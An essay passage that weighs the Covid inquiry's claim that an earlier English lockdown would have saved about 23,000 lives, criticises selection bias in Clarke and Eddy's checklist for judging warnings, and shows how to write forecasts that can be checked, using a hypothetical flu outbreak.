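In the model, an earlier lockdown reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with an interval from 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Locking down a week later increased deaths to 132,800. Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown could also lead to a larger second wave, whose deaths would not be included in a count ending in July.

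The estimate depends on how fast infections were growing. Acting a week earlier would cut infections by about 70 percent if they were doubling every four days, and by about 45 percent if they were doubling every eight. *Matching Theory and Evidence on Covid-19 using a Stochastic Network SIR Model* (2021) used a different model and found that locking down a week earlier would have cut the peak share of people infected from 5.3 to 2.3 percent. This only partly supports the estimate, because both models assume that the measures caused infections to fall.

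In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the inquiry for overstating the certainty of the figure by writing that modelling "has established" the saving. Ferguson told the regulator that the scenario had brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the legal lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that the wording was too definitive, but that the inquiry's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence it had heard.

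*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) summarises further objections from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions, that the model combines legal and voluntary changes, and that it was a scenario exercise without peer review. They are right that it combines the two, but the journal *Science Translational Medicine* had published the study in 2021.

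They also argue that infections peaked before the lockdown. Deaths peaked on 8 April, and Heneghan and Jefferson, in *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began*, count back about three weeks to place the peak in infections in mid-March. The statistician Simon Wood and his colleagues made the same argument more carefully in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024). They reconstructed daily infections from daily deaths, allowing for the wide variation in the time from infection to death, and found that infections in England were falling before each of the three lockdowns. Surveys of random samples gave similar results. Wood's group adds that governments impose lockdowns as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and that every wave eventually falls. Cases would therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it even if lockdowns did nothing.

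This is good evidence that infections could have begun to fall without the legal order of 23 March. It is weaker evidence against the estimate of 23,000, because that scenario also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier. If those measures and people's own caution were already reducing infections, the same changes would have started from fewer infections. But people might have been less cautious on 9 March, when fewer had died, and the model cannot show how cautious they would have been.

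A lockdown can also save lives by making infections fall faster. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) points out that deaths fell by 28 percent a week during the lockdown of early 2021, and that 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by, say, 10 percent a week, about 65,100 people would have died.

Other critics rely on *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, a meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), which found that lockdowns in spring 2020 had a relatively small effect on Covid-19 deaths. The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), puts the average reduction at just over 3 percent and says a 48 percent cut from one extra week is not credible. However, Herby and colleagues count any single compulsory measure as a lockdown and estimate what compulsion added to voluntary caution.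 The inquiry's 48 percent is for bringing both compulsion and voluntary caution forward, so the two numbers measure different things.

Paton also cites a study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. But a country may lock down early because the virus arrived there early, which would hide any benefit. His example of Sweden is stronger evidence. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures and had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe, which suggests that a legal order is not always necessary. But Sweden's experience does not show that a country can safely delay voluntary measures.

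Acting a week earlier would probably have saved thousands of lives in England's first wave of Covid. Nobody knows how many of those lives depended on a legal order, and the estimate of 23,000 is too precise.

### Which warnings people remember

Judging warnings in general requires a fair sample, which well-known accounts of people who were right but ignored do not provide. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had foreseen disasters. One was Ivor van Heerden, who concluded before Hurricane Katrina that New Orleans's levees were inadequate. From such cases they built a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the person warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics, according to Clarke's essay *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette. Clarke describes a sound warner as a recognised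 expert who relies on data and invites other experts to prove them wrong, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*.

These are sensible qualities, but Clarke and Eddy chose people who had turned out to be right, so their cases can't show that the qualities identify correct warnings. Suppose that 1,000 experts give warnings, 20 are correct, and 18 of those 20 pass the checklist. If 30 percent of the other 980 also pass, that adds 294 people, and only about 6 percent of those who pass are right. A study of only the 20 correct experts would leave out those 294 people.

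A researcher could draw a fair sample in four steps:

1. Choose a source that recorded warnings before anyone knew the outcome, such as all testimony to a legislature's committees over ten years, and include every warning that meets a fixed definition.
2. Remove names and dates, and ask people who don't know what happened to apply the checklist.
3. Record whether anyone acted and whether the harm came.
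4. Compare how often correct and incorrect warnings passed.

The preparedness paradox complicates the third step. If people acted and no harm came, the researcher may not know whether the threat was real. The researcher should put such warnings in a separate category and calculate the result twice, counting them first as correct and then as false.

Clarke and Eddy's checklist has not passed a test like this. Parts of it also explain why people ignore a warning but don't show whether it is true. Officials may dismiss a danger because it has never happened before, but they dismiss imaginary dangers for the same reason. David Sencer, who recommended the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, was a recognised expert with laboratory evidence and the support of other specialists, and would probably have scored well on the checklist.

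The book's own warnings are a better test, because Clarke and Eddy applied the checklist to dangers that had not yet happened. They profiled a journalist who warned of a pandemic, and one came within three years. That counts in their favour, though flu pandemics in 1957, 1968 and 2009 had already made another likely eventually. Clarke also told an audience at MIT that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. The sea is rising by less than half a centimetre a year, and it would have to rise by an average of about 12 centimetres a year to reach even 6 metres by 2075. His forecast will probably prove wrong, but it can be checked because it gives figures and dates.

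### What to write down in advance

Many warnings lack such details. Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, but he named no test that would show whether one could, so people may still disagree in September 2027 about whether he was right. Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is even harder to judge, because if he is right, ten years will most likely pass without extinction. People who give such warnings can make them easier to check by also forecasting earlier signs, such as how many organisations AI agents will break into in the coming year.

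A useful record states what will happen with and without action, by what date and on what measure, and what would show that the forecast was wrong. The officials in Riverton, the imaginary city with 60 flu patients on 5 March, could publish this alongside their warning:

> We will count the flu patients in Riverton's hospitals at noon each day and publish the number. If people take no new precautions, the count will reach 960 between 21 and 25 March. If at least half the people in our street counts wear masks from 7 March, new admissions will be falling by 4 April. We expect 240 to 340 patients on 15 March, whatever people do now. If there are fewer than 180, we were wrong about how fast the flu is spreading, and we will say so that day. If that many people wear masks and new admissions are still rising on 4 April, we were wrong about the masks.

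The new masks take two weeks to affect the count, so they cannot have changed it by the check on 15 March, and their success cannot make the forecast look wrong. Officials will also know by then, at least six days before the beds are due to fill, whether to prepare for a harsher measure or withdraw the warning.
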